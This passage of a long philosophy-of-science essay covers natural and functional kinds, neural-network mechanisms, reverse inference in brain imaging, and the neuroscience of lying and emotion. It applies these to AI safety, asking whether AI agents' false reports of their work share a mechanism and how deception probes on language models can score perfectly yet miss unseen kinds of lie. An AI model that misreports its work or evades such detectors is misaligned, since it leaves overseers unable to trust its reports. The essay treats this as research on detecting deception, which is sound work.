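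So the first half of Shapiro's dilemma is too quick, because realisers can differ causally in many ways and still share the causal properties that produce a particular effect. Weiskopf acknowledges that the standard explanation of Mach bands may be wrong, since people don't seem to see them where the light changes abruptly, although simple models of lateral inhibition predict them there. But he points out that lateral inhibition would still be a function with several realisers.

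Weiskopf also proposes a different test for functional kinds. He doubts that many interesting generalisations hold for all short-term memory stores, whether in brains or computers. In his view, memory stores are a kind because they appear in many successful models of how animals and machines do things. Another example is the central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a regular rhythm for activities such as swimming or digestion. When Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated versions of a three-neuron circuit from a lobster, more than 450,000 produced the right rhythm. A biologist can include a pattern generator in a model of lobster digestion without knowing which version the lobster has. For Weiskopf, being a kind is a matter of degree, depending on how important a component is to such models and how widely those models apply.

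Buckner (2015), in *Functional kinds*, is sceptical of this attempt to defend functional kinds without relying on laws. Critics also argue that we learn less from functional kinds than from other kinds about what would happen if things were different. *A Defence of Functional Kinds* replies that these critics overlook what multiple realisability itself contributes to explanations of this sort. Even if Weiskopf is right about what makes something a kind, his test gives a developer less than she needs. A model of an AI agent may need a component called "planner" to explain how the agent books a flight, but a finding about that planner won't necessarily hold for another agent's.

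### When are two realisers really different?

The debate so far has taken for granted that people can recognise multiple realisation when they see it. Thomas Polger and Shapiro think that philosophers have been careless about this. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro set four conditions for saying that things of types A and B are different realisers of a kind:

1. One system of classification puts A and B in the same kind.
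2. Another system puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate A from B are among those that make both of them members of the shared kind.
4. The difference between A and B is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

Digital and analogue watches meet all four. Both keep time, but a jeweller would repair them differently. They differ in the parts that keep time, and the difference is much greater than between two analogue watches. As Polger and Shapiro explain in *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017), an hourglass and a digital watch don't count as two realisers of "watch", because an hourglass isn't enough like a watch. Two corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third condition, since colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. If one handle is slightly longer than the other, the difference affects how they work, but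 it is only ordinary variation, so they fail the fourth.

The conditions exclude some famous cases. In one series of experiments, scientists rewired the brains of ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the region that normally handles sound. The ferrets learned to see, though less well than other ferrets. According to a review published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), Polger and Shapiro don't count this as a second way of realising vision, because they think the rewired region doesn't process vision in a relevantly different way from an ordinary visual region. They regard the remaining differences as ordinary variation.

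Weiskopf argues that lateral inhibition passes tests of this sort, because the retinas differ in their cells, chemicals and wiring, and these differences have many effects besides slightly different inhibition. The conditions don't remove the problem about detail that Craver raised, since someone still has to choose the two systems of classification, but anyone who applies the conditions must state that choice.

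### Two ways to add on a clock face

Neural networks offer an example that researchers can study in much more detail than any retina. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of twelve. They found that networks could learn at least two different methods from the same training examples.

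Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a twelve-hour circle, 2 is at 60 degrees and 4 is at 120 degrees. The "clock" method adds the angles to get 180 degrees, which is the position of 6. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply numbers from the two inputs, because

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The "pizza" method takes the point halfway between the two inputs. For 2 and 4, this midpoint is at 90 degrees, half of 180. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint. This needs an operation like taking an absolute value, which a network's simple units can do more easily than multiplication.

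The pizza method, unlike the clock method, can't distinguish between pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On the twelve-hour circle, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only its main circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent. A clock network with three circles got every answer right.

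The researchers had other evidence that the methods differ. Taking a midpoint treats both inputs alike, so a small change to either should affect the output in the same way. The average cosine similarity between these effects was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract one. It compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 11 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and several leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, but only 11 does both. In the networks, each circle supplies an approximate clue by favouring a set of candidate answers, and the correct answer is the one that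 all the circles favour.

Polger and Shapiro's conditions still apply if we classify the networks by the steps they carry out. Clock and pizza networks both add, so they meet the first condition, and they use different operations, so they meet the second. They meet the third because those operations do the adding. The fourth is the most open to dispute, because two clock networks may also differ in which circles they use or how strongly they favour the right answer. Replacing multiplication with a midpoint and an absolute value is a larger change, and it creates a new weakness, so I count it as a difference in kind.

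 McCracken and colleagues don't dispute this, since they accept that very different circuits can carry out the abstract method.

Their work also shows which findings carry over from one kind of network to another. In clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, the number of differently ordered circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of values on the clock face. They argue mathematically that, under certain assumptions, each extra circle sharply reduces the support for wrong answers, so a network needs only a few more circles for a much larger clock face. But someone who had studied only clock networks would not have predicted the trouble with opposite numbers.

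### Networks that compensate for damage

A language model can also keep performing a task after researchers disable part of it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) disabled a model's attention layers one at a time while it recalled facts. When they disabled one of these layers, which move information between positions in the text, another often changed its behaviour to compensate. They also found that some late layers normally reduce the model's support for its most likely answer. The model had not been trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might have trained it to compensate for disabled parts.

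Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same sort of compensation when they disabled individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. It occurred in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary text as well as narrow tasks. The compensation was imperfect, varied a great deal between prompts, and sometimes more than made up for the lost effect.

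Part of the repair came from a step near the end of the network that rescales activations to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks their overall size from 10 to 8, dividing by 8 instead of 10 makes everything that remains 25 per cent larger. Another part came from small groups of neurons that normally work against an answer and do so less when the head is missing.

These findings don't establish that the intact and damaged networks meet Polger and Shapiro's conditions for being two realisers of one function. Both networks can recall a fact, and different parts contribute to the recall, so the first three conditions are arguably met. The fourth is the problem, because rescaling makes the remaining contributions larger without introducing a new method, and neurons that oppose an answer less are still doing what they did before. This resembles the rewired ferrets more than it resembles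 digital and analogue watches. A layer that retrieved the same fact through different steps would be a better candidate, but compensation alone doesn't show that this happened.

Self-repair still complicates the search for common causes. If researchers disable a component that they think produces false reports, and the false reports continue, later layers may have made up for the loss. Alternatively, the component may have played no part, or a second mechanism may have been producing some of the reports all along. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to measure how the later layers change when the component is missing.

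### What a functional safety category would need

A safety category defined by what a model does needs at least one generalisation that goes beyond its definition and holds across the different mechanisms that produce the behaviour. For example, false reports misstate the work by definition, but it would be a discovery that models make more of them when a tool is missing. To test this, a developer would need false reports from different mechanisms, just as the geologists needed some nephrite, because more reports from the same mechanism wouldn't show whether the generalisation holds for the others.

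The developer also needs a reason to expect the generalisation to hold for mechanisms she hasn't studied. One possible reason is that the generalisation follows from the function itself, as Mach bands are supposed to follow from lateral inhibition. For example, an accurate check of each report against the log of what happened should catch false reports whatever mechanism produced them, because the check depends only on whether the report matches what happened.

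Instances of a category may also resemble each other because they share a history. *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* argues that instances of a religion or ideology share many properties because people copy them from one another, and that the same social learning should lead us to expect multiple realisation. Language models may resemble each other for a similar reason, since developers train them on overlapping collections of human writing. A grading scheme that rewards claims of success could also strengthen any mechanism that produces those claims, whether imitation or reasoning about grades. We would then have reason to expect similar behaviour in situations like those in training, but less reason to expect it in other situations.

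Neither reason justifies much confidence that one remedy will work on every mechanism. A developer would have to test it separately on each mechanism she knows about, and would have little basis for predicting its effect on mechanisms she hasn't discovered.

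## The search for mental categories in the brain

Long before anyone could look inside a language model, neuroscientists took everyday categories such as memory, attention and language from psychology and looked for the part of the brain responsible for each. In *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*, Viola traces this one-to-one mapping back to phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading a person's character from the bumps on their skull. The list of mental functions that a science of the mind takes to exist is now called its cognitive ontology.

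Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve cell activity. This evidence doesn't fit the one-to-one model, because most regions are active in many sorts of task and most functions use many regions. For example, researchers routinely study remembering by having people memorise a list of words or recall a childhood experience, but the two tasks activate partly different regions. *How to build a cognitive ontology* points out that this many-to-many mapping makes it hard to tell which mental capacity a set of brain data explains.

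### Reasoning backwards from brain activity

In a typical experiment, researchers give people a task that should engage some mental process and see which brain regions become active. Reverse inference starts from activity in a region and infers the process that supposedly caused it. In one rat study, a region linked to reward was more active in mothers suckling their pups than in mothers given cocaine, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". That conclusion follows only if the region responds to little besides reward.

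The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), worked out how much such an inference is worth. He used Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a process L is engaged once a region has shown activity A:

P(L | A) = P(A | L) P(L) / [P(A | L) P(L) + P(A | not L) P(not L)]

P(L) is the prior probability that the process is engaged, before anyone looks at the scan. P(A | L) is how often the region is active when the process is engaged, and P(A | not L) is how often it is active otherwise.

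Poldrack's example was Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide there. The cube was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19.1 per cent) and in 199 of the 2,353 others (8.5 per cent). The ratio of the two percentages, called the Bayes factor, is about 2.3, and by a common convention anything below 3 is weak evidence. If the prior probability that language is engaged is 0.5, activity in the cube raises it to 0.69. If the prior is 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.36, which means that language is still probably not engaged.

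One remedy is to look at a smaller region. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and fell to 1.7 for one of 40 millimetres. Another remedy is to raise the prior with evidence from behaviour. Poldrack's example is a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that some moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a person off a bridge to save several people, engage emotion more than other dilemmas do. They also found that people took longer to call such an act appropriate than inappropriate, and attributed the delay to emotional conflict. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) objects that the brain regions used for the inference take part in many processes, so their activity is a poor guide to whether emotion was involved.

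Poldrack's calculation also depends on the category "language". If one small area handled only grammar, it would be inactive in most experiments on speech sounds, so it would look like a poor sign of language even though it was an excellent sign of grammar. The database sorted experiments into broad classes such as attention, language and reasoning, and Poldrack doubted that these matched the organisation of the mind very well. He concluded that strong reverse inferences would require a better cognitive ontology.

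### Keeping or changing the categories

A cautious response is to keep the categories and improve the tasks. If a region seems to serve both memory and attention, the memory task may also have required attention, and a better task would separate the two. *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds* is sympathetic to the existing categories. It argues that an account of mental capacities should stay faithful to the practice of psychologists and neuroscientists and avoid revision for purely philosophical reasons. But better tasks will not help if the category itself groups unrelated things.

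In *Functional Ontologies for Cognition* (2005), Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed changing the labels given to brain regions. They discussed a region at the back of the brain that is active when people read words, name pictures and do several other tasks. They looked for a description that would cover all of these tasks, and suggested that the region integrates sensory and motor information, rather than calling it a reading area. However, a label broad enough to cover everything a region does may be too vague to predict what the region will do in a new task.

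Michael Anderson attributes the many uses of brain regions to neural reuse, in which circuits that evolved or developed for one purpose are put to others, often without losing the first. Broca's area, for instance, is involved in language but also in preparing and recognising movements. Anderson would therefore describe each region by how strongly it takes part in many kinds of task, and use these profiles to revise psychology's categories. If reuse is as common as he thinks, finding the same region active in two tasks is weak evidence that the tasks belong to one mental kind.

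Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) favoured borrowing tools from biomedical informatics, in which researchers record a field's concepts and the relations between them in a form that computers can search. Beam, Potts and colleagues, in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021), went further and used a computer to derive the categories from the literature.

The researchers collected 18,155 brain-imaging articles. For each article, they recorded which of 1,683 psychological terms it used and which of 118 brain structures it reported as active. They then measured whether each term and structure appeared together more often than chance would predict. For example, if a term appears in 1 per cent of articles and a structure in 10 per cent, chance predicts that both will appear in 0.1 per cent. If both appear in 0.5 per cent, they occur together five times as often as chance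 predicts. An algorithm grouped structures with similar links to the terms into circuits, and the researchers assigned each circuit the terms that best predicted activity in it and were best predicted by that activity.

With six groups, the domains were memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Emotion had no domain of its own, and its terms were spread over memory, reward and cognition. With eight groups, the memory domain split into one for memory, centred on the hippocampus, and one for emotion, centred on the amygdala. Whether emotion gets its own domain therefore depends on how many groups the researchers tell the program to form, which is Craver's problem about the level of detail again. Beam and colleagues say that no number is best for every purpose.

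Beam and colleagues compared the six domains with two expert-written lists: the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), which psychiatrists use for diagnosis, and the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework of basic mental functions from the US National Institute of Mental Health. On articles held back from the analysis, reported brain activity predicted the terms of the new domains better than those of either expert list. The new domains also divided the literature into more distinct subfields than RDoC did. The DSM did too, which is more surprising because RDoC was meant to be closer to the workings of the brain.

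Some advantage for the new domains is unsurprising, because the procedure chose their terms for this sort of prediction, while the experts had other purposes. The 1,683 terms also came from existing lists, so the procedure could regroup psychology's vocabulary but not add missing concepts. Still, the brain data affected the result. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the terms alone, the result looked more like the two expert lists.

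Muhammad Ali Khalidi, whose account of kinds as nodes in causal networks was described earlier, argues in his book *Cognitive Ontology* that psychology should keep its own categories. Neuroscientists often classify by what is inside the head, but he thinks cognitive kinds depend partly on a person's surroundings and history. For example, someone remembers falling off a bicycle only if the fall happened, and a brain scan can't show whether it did. Khalidi thinks it is more productive for psychology and neuroscience to constrain each other than to look for the neural correlate of each mental category.

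Khalidi's argument applies well to deception, which also depends on more than what is inside the speaker's head. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, likewise thinks that everyday mental categories are unlikely to map neatly onto the brain, and discusses eliminating them as one possible response. Khalidi's view shows why a poor match isn't enough to justify eliminating them. But even if psychologists are entitled to keep a category, it may still be a bad guide to unobserved cases, so its defenders have to show from behaviour that findings carry over to those cases.

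### The circle between tasks and categories

Revising categories from brain data assumes that the data can be read without relying on the categories. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, argue that they can't. Their example is response inhibition, the ability to stop an action that one is about to perform. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see a face unless a signal tells them to stop. In the Simon task, they may have to press a button on the left when something appears on the right, which means suppressing the urge to respond on the right. Researchers use both to measure response inhibition, but the Simon task might instead measure how people choose between responses. The argument then goes round in a circle:

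1. Researchers can't observe a capacity directly, so they need some other way to tell whether two tasks measure the same one. Francken and colleagues call this the operationalization problem.
2. An obvious way is to check whether the tasks engage the same neural mechanism.
3. Comparing mechanisms requires the two decisions that Craver described earlier: how much detail to ignore (the abstraction problem) and where a mechanism begins and ends (the boundary problem).
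4. Both decisions depend on what is relevant to the capacity, and researchers know the capacity only through the tasks.

Brain imaging researchers usually count a region as part of a mechanism if it is more active during a task than during a comparison condition. If they choose a different task or comparison, they get a different mechanism. So when researchers use a category to choose the task and comparison, that category can help determine the evidence that later seems to confirm it.

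Francken and colleagues don't think the circle is vicious, because researchers can end up with better tasks than they started with. Their example is how expectations help people see. Some experiments suggested that the brain suppresses signals that match expectations, and others suggested that it sharpens them. These count as one mechanism when described coarsely but as two when described in more detail. Kok and colleagues then designed a new task, in which people learned from sounds which pattern to expect, and found evidence for sharpening. The concept of temperature improved in a similar way, as people started with the feeling of heat and developed thermometers and theories that could correct that feeling.

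This reply works if each round produces predictions that could fail. Francken and colleagues concede that tasks, categories and mechanisms might also reach a stable fit that is worse than an alternative nobody has considered. New kinds of task are therefore a better test than agreement among a field's own measurements, which is not enough by itself.

### Lying in the scanner

Research on human lying shows these problems in a category that AI safety also uses. In *Neural correlates of different types of deception*, Ganis, Kosslyn and colleagues (2003) tested whether different lies use different neural systems by comparing rehearsed lies that fitted into a coherent story with spontaneous lies that didn't. The rehearsed lies produced more activity in the right anterior frontal cortex, and the spontaneous ones produced more in the anterior cingulate and visual areas. In several areas, including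 the front of the prefrontal cortex on both sides, both kinds of lie produced more activity than telling the truth.

Ganis and colleagues concluded that different types of lie depend, at least in part, on distinct networks. Their reasoning is what Henson (2006) calls forward inference, which uses qualitatively different patterns of activity to distinguish between theories of what the mind is doing. It is usually safer than reverse inference because it doesn't require anyone to know what each region is for. But the two types of lie differed both in rehearsal and in whether they fitted a story, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Ofen and colleagues (2017), in *Neural correlates of deception*, found that activity in some regions also depended on whether people lied about their experiences or their opinions.

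Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have mostly looked for what different lies have in common. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021) pooled 45 studies and found seven clusters that were more active during deception than honesty, including the insula on both sides of the brain. It also describes three earlier meta-analyses. The first, by Christ and colleagues, found 13 peaks of activity related to deception, 10 of them in regions associated with working memory, inhibiting responses or switching between tasks. Lisofsky and colleagues later included more realistic, interactive experiments and found almost the same network.

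Most of the shared brain activity may have little to do with deception as such, so it may not show that deception is a single kind. A liar usually has to keep two versions of events in mind and hold back the true one, and many honest tasks make similar demands. Telling the truth is sometimes just as demanding.

Two experiments show how a study's design can produce apparent signs of deception. Hakun and colleagues had three people each pick a number and then watch a series of numbers in the scanner. Prefrontal and parietal regions responded more to the chosen number when participants denied having picked it, but also when they only looked and gave no answer. Gamer and colleagues had people memorise a banknote and a playing card, then press a button whenever any item appeared. The memorised items produced extra activity in prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had linked to lying,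 though nobody was lying. In both experiments, the brain may have been responding to an item's familiarity or importance.

In more than half of the studies that Meier and colleagues pooled, the experimenters told participants to lie, so the participants may not have been trying to fool anyone. Meier and colleagues classify at least seven others as involving neither instructed nor natural deception, including one in which people evaluated other people's lies and one in which they tested conditional statements. An overlap among such varied tasks could be a discovery about deception, or it could reflect general mental effort, and pooling more studies of the same sort won't settle which.

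The evidence suggests that lies often share some processes, but that different kinds of lie also use different ones. Nobody has found a brain region whose activity means that a person is lying. These findings give little reason to expect a single mechanism behind all lies, though "lie" can still be a useful category.

### Lessons for language models

Poldrack's point about base rates also applies to artificial neural networks. Suppose a feature is active in 90 per cent of a model's deceptive replies and 5 per cent of its honest ones. The Bayes factor is 18, far higher than the one for Broca's area. But if only one reply in a thousand is deceptive, then in every thousand replies the feature will be active in an average of 0.9 deceptive ones and about 50 honest ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the replies in which it is active will be deceptive. A researcher who tested the feature on equal numbers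 of lies and honest statements would not see this problem.

If a model is told to hide a password, its activations may differ when the password comes up simply because the password is important in the prompt. The experiments with numbers and playing cards suggest that researchers should therefore also record the activations when the model reads or repeats the password with no reason to hide it. Without that comparison, a probe meant to detect deception might be detecting secrets instead.

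Other difficulties are specific to brains, or at least much worse there. An fMRI scan measures blood oxygen in patches of tissue that each contain many cells, so it can miss divisions within a patch. For example, Beam and colleagues' map has a single circuit for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, although recordings from nerve cells in the rodent amygdala show separate divisions for the two. Researchers who study an artificial neural network can record every activation exactly. They can also run the same model twice on prompts that differ by one word, whereas a person who has lied once is no longer in the same state for the second attempt.

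The biggest difference between the two methods is that researchers can test whether a network's lies depend on a direction in its activations by removing that direction, while brain imaging shows only that a region is active during lies. The test can miss a real effect if other parts of the network compensate for the removal, which is called self-repair. Researchers can also check whether the removal affects honest replies that require as much effort, which could separate deception from mental effort far more clearly than a brain scan can.

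The circle that Francken and colleagues describe remains even with complete access to a model's internals. Before training a probe, a researcher still has to decide which replies count as deceptive and which honest replies to compare them with. If every deceptive example is an instructed lie, the researcher may find a precise and causally important direction for following instructions to say false things. Testing whether that direction is also involved in false reports that nobody asked for requires examples of such reports.

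## Whether emotions and concepts are natural kinds

Philosophers and psychologists had already been arguing for more than two decades about whether emotion is a natural kind when Beam and colleagues found that emotion's place in their map depended on the number of groups. The dispute is partly about the facts and partly about how much the members of a kind need to have in common.

### One word for unlike things

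The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in a 1997 book that no single scientific theory will explain everything people call an emotion. His later article *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?* restates the argument with examples. A man waiting outside a nightclub feels a sharp poke in the back and spins round with a threatening expression, his body ready to fight. Griffiths calls this response an affect program, which is fast and automatic, occurs in all human cultures, and depends on old brain structures that humans share with many other vertebrates. Another man thinks over years of fault-finding in his marriage and feels deep guilt. Such guilt can last much longer than an affect program and can shape a person's plans.

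Griffiths compares emotion to vitamins. Vitamins are easy to define as chemicals that people need and can't make for themselves, or can make only in good conditions. But they do different jobs in the body, and deficiency diseases have different causes and outcomes, so a biologist can study vitamin D but has little to discover about vitamins in general.

For Griffiths, a category is minimally natural if it allows predictions that are better than chance, but science needs categories that allow reliable predictions about many properties. He thinks emotion falls short of this for psychology and neuroscience, based on the evolutionary distinction between homologous and analogous traits. Homologous traits descend from a common ancestor, and their mechanisms tend to be alike even when their uses have changed. Analogous traits do the same job but evolved separately, like the wings of bats and birds,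 and their mechanisms tend to differ. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux could learn about human fear from rats because rat fear and human fear are homologous. Fear in an octopus would be only analogous. Griffiths thinks the affect program for fear and the more complex kinds of fear are also only analogous, since what they share is a response to danger.

The same distinction is a reason for caution in generalizing across language models. A finding about how one chatbot deceives is more likely to hold for another if both come from the same pretrained network than if all they share is that they sometimes mislead users.

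Some theorists reply that complex emotions contain basic ones as ingredients. Griffiths finds this promising but thinks large differences would remain. Sexual jealousy, for example, is a response to a complicated social situation, and no mixture of anger and loss would be specific to that situation. The philosopher Louis Charland argues that all emotions share a single core process, which people experience as feelings. Griffiths answers that these feelings vary so much that scientists would still need to divide them into kinds.

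### Barrett's case against anger and fear

Griffiths denied that emotion is a natural kind but kept affect programs, including one for anger. In *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argued that even categories such as anger and fear are not natural kinds. She reasoned that if anger is a natural kind, its instances must share either a distinctive set of responses or a cause.

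No study had measured people's faces, voices, bodies, actions and reported feelings all at once, but many had measured two or three of these. The correlations ranged from modest to zero, and some were negative. A few studies found stronger correlations. One found effect sizes of 0.73 and 0.74 between people's facial expressions and their reports of amusement and sadness. The effect sizes were higher still, from 0.76 to 0.90, when researchers asked only about broader properties, namely how pleasant and how intense a feeling was.

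Barrett acknowledges that the best evidence that emotions are natural kinds comes from experiments in which people name the emotion on a face. In a meta-analysis, people judging faces from other cultures chose the expected label 58 per cent of the time on average, well above chance. They did best with happiness, at 79 per cent. But many of these studies used exaggerated poses and gave people a short list of words to choose from, and agreement falls when people can use their own words. Babies of four to seven months seemed to tell happy faces from angry ones, but they were going by whether the teeth showed, just as an image classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow.

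Defenders of basic emotions explain the weak correlations by saying that people hide their feelings, that heart rate and facial muscles react at different speeds, and that few experimenters can make a volunteer furious. Barrett replies that it is equally plausible that the clusters don't exist. Both sides can explain the same data, so useful experiments would separately measure how much people hide their feelings.

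Barrett also sets a stricter test than Boyd does. She requires a kind's properties to appear reliably in every instance, whereas Boyd's homeostatic property cluster (HPC) kinds can have members that lack some of them. Weak correlations among anger's properties are therefore strong evidence against a fixed signature but weaker evidence against a cluster, to a degree that depends on how loose a cluster may be.

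### How the brain might construct an emotion

Barrett's alternative is called psychological construction. Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, in *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), which Barrett co-wrote, describe four processes that combine to make an instance of anger or fear:

1. The brain represents the state of the body, often as a feeling that is pleasant or unpleasant and more or less aroused. They call this core affect.
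2. The brain uses memories of similar situations to interpret the feeling. A racing heart might become a symptom of illness, anger at a rude driver, or fear of an exam.
3. Words such as "anger" hold the category together. Its instances have too little in common for people to learn it from resemblance alone.
4. Attention helps to determine which memories the brain uses and which it suppresses.

These processes overlap in time, and none is specific to emotion. Two cases of anger may therefore differ in the face, body and brain, and still both be anger because the person has interpreted them using the same learned category. A person with different categories might have the same racing heart and feel something else.

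Lindquist and colleagues tested this account against its rival by pooling 240 comparisons from 91 brain-imaging studies of anger, sadness, fear, disgust and happiness. The rival view locates each emotion in a particular brain region. Its most popular versions put fear in the amygdala, disgust in the anterior insula, anger in the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness in the anterior cingulate cortex. Lindquist and colleagues checked whether a region becomes active in every instance of an emotion (consistency) and for no other emotion (specificity).

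Every brain region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. Compared with the rest of the brain, parts of the amygdala responded more consistently when people perceived fear in others than when they perceived other emotions. The amygdala showed no such increase when people felt fear themselves, but it did when they felt disgust. The left anterior insula was more likely to be active when people felt angry than when they felt any other emotion. The orbitofrontal cortex was more closely linked to disgust than to anger in most of the analyses, and the anterior cingulate had no special link to sadness.

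Lindquist and colleagues suggest that the amygdala responds to things that are new or uncertain and might matter, which would explain why frightening and disgusting pictures both activate it. This fits the data, but the construction hypothesis was also easier to satisfy. They acknowledge that the rival view requires very specific results, while theirs requires only that several processes contribute to several emotions. Kober, Barrett and colleagues (2008) sorted active regions into groups in *Functional grouping and cortical–subcortical interactions in emotion*, an earlier meta-analysis of 162 studies. Lindquist and colleagues match these groups to the four processes, which is itself a reverse inference, with the weaknesses that Poldrack described.

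### The case for basic emotions

Other pooled analyses have supported basic emotions. Some found brain activity that distinguishes each of the five emotions from each of the others in pairwise comparisons. This is compatible with no region being specific to one emotion, because a region can be more active in fear than in anger and still be active in both. In 2011, Lench, Flores and Bench pooled experiments that induce emotions and claimed support for natural kinds. *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2013), a comment on their paper, argued that emotions are constructed.

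The best evidence for a fear circuit comes from studies of brain damage and stimulation, which show more about causes than scans do. When a rat freezes at a tone it has learned to associate with a shock, its amygdala supports the accompanying changes in heart rate and blood pressure. A person with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain reported no fear when handling snakes and spiders. But amygdala activity falls in people who are preparing to give a speech, which many find frightening, and rats can avoid a dangerous place without using the amygdala. The amygdala may therefore be essential to some kinds of fear and unimportant in others.

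The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed that mammals inherit separate circuits for fear, rage and several other emotions, running through the periaqueductal gray, a small region deep in the brain. Lindquist and colleagues reply that activity there depends on the animal's action rather than its emotion. A rat in danger may freeze, run away or kick bedding towards the threat, and each response has its own circuit. But they say brain imaging is too coarse to test whether such a small region contains separate circuits, so their meta-analysis can't refute Panksepp.

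If Lindquist and colleagues are right about these circuits, freezing is a better candidate for a natural kind than fear is. *How to Define Emotions Scientifically* defends a similar position. It agrees with the constructionists that traditional emotion categories aren't natural kinds, but rejects the claim that only the basic ingredients of emotion can be natural kinds. Scientists might still find kinds of emotion if they heavily revised the traditional categories.

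### What a successful classifier shows

An emotion could have a distinctive pattern of activity across many brain regions even if no single region is specific to it. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* looks for patterns that would identify an emotion across different studies and contexts. It predicts that emotions emerge from networks that also serve attention, memory and other basic processes. According to *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, a review of this research, the method also produces a summary map of brain activity for each emotion.

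A summary can identify a category without resembling any of its members. Suppose anger always activates two of three brain regions, with each pair equally common, and fear activates just one. A program that counts active regions can distinguish anger from fear every time. Yet the average map of anger will show all three regions at two-thirds strength, a pattern that no angry person has, and no single region is active in every case of anger. A constructionist can therefore accept that the program works perfectly and still deny that anger has a signature in the brain.

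This objection shows that a classifier can succeed even when the members of a category share no essence. It is weaker against HPC theory, because Boyd allows loose clusters like "two of these three regions". On that theory, it matters whether the pattern also predicts other things, such as how the person will behave or which drug will calm them. By Griffiths's standard, a classifier that beats chance shows only that its categories are minimally natural.

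Probes on language models have the same weakness. Suppose a model tells three types of lie, and each changes its activations along a different dimension. Honest statements are at (0, 0, 0), and the lies are at (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). A researcher who averages the lies and subtracts the honest average gets the direction (1, 1, 1). A probe that uses this direction adds up the three numbers, so every lie scores 3 and every honest statement scores 0, which gives a perfect AUC of 1.

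But the three types of lie have nothing in common here except that they aren't honest statements. The directions for any two of them are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. If the researcher removes the average direction, a lie at (3, 0, 0) moves to (2, −1, −1), which is still about 82 per cent as far from the honest statements as before. A probe trained only on the first type would give the other two the same score as honest statements, so its AUC on them would be 0.5. Testing on a type of lie absent from training would therefore reveal a problem that can't be seen from the perfect score.

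### Machery and Weiskopf on concepts

Psychologists have had a parallel argument about concepts. The philosopher Edouard Machery defines a person's concept of dogs as the knowledge about dogs that they keep in long-term memory and use by default when they categorise or reason. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, sets out the three types of knowledge that Machery thinks fit this definition:

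- A prototype stores typical features. People recognise a bird faster if it has many features that are typical of birds.
- An exemplar stores what someone knows about a particular member. A person might judge whether something is a bird by comparing it to Tweety, the cartoon canary.
- A theory stores knowledge about causes and similar matters. If a guest at a party jumps into the pool fully dressed, people infer that she is drunk because that would explain what she did.

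Machery argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories differ in what they store and in how the mind uses them. He counts each as a natural kind, but not concepts as a whole. He thinks psychologists have wasted effort arguing about which of the three a concept really is, and would do better to drop the word "concept".

Daniel Weiskopf, who defends functional kinds, agrees with Machery that prototypes, exemplars and theories are kinds but thinks that concepts are a kind as well. Taylor (2018) recounts their exchange in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*. Weiskopf observes that all concepts can combine with others, as "wooden" and "spoon" do in "wooden spoon". Machery accepts this but replies that the three types probably play different parts in combination. Weiskopf adds that people keep all their concepts in long-term memory, and Machery answers that the rules for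 storing and retrieving them are probably different. Weiskopf also argues that people acquire prototypes and exemplars by the same mechanism, but Machery replies that the processes are alike only when described very coarsely.

Löhr objects to Machery's choice of properties. Machery sorts knowledge by its content, but Löhr thinks psychologists should look at how pieces of information connect in memory, because this determines when people retrieve them. Löhr argues that the three types don't differ in any important way in this respect. If Löhr is right, whether concepts are a natural kind depends on which properties people compare as well as how closely they compare them.

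### Taylor's diagnosis

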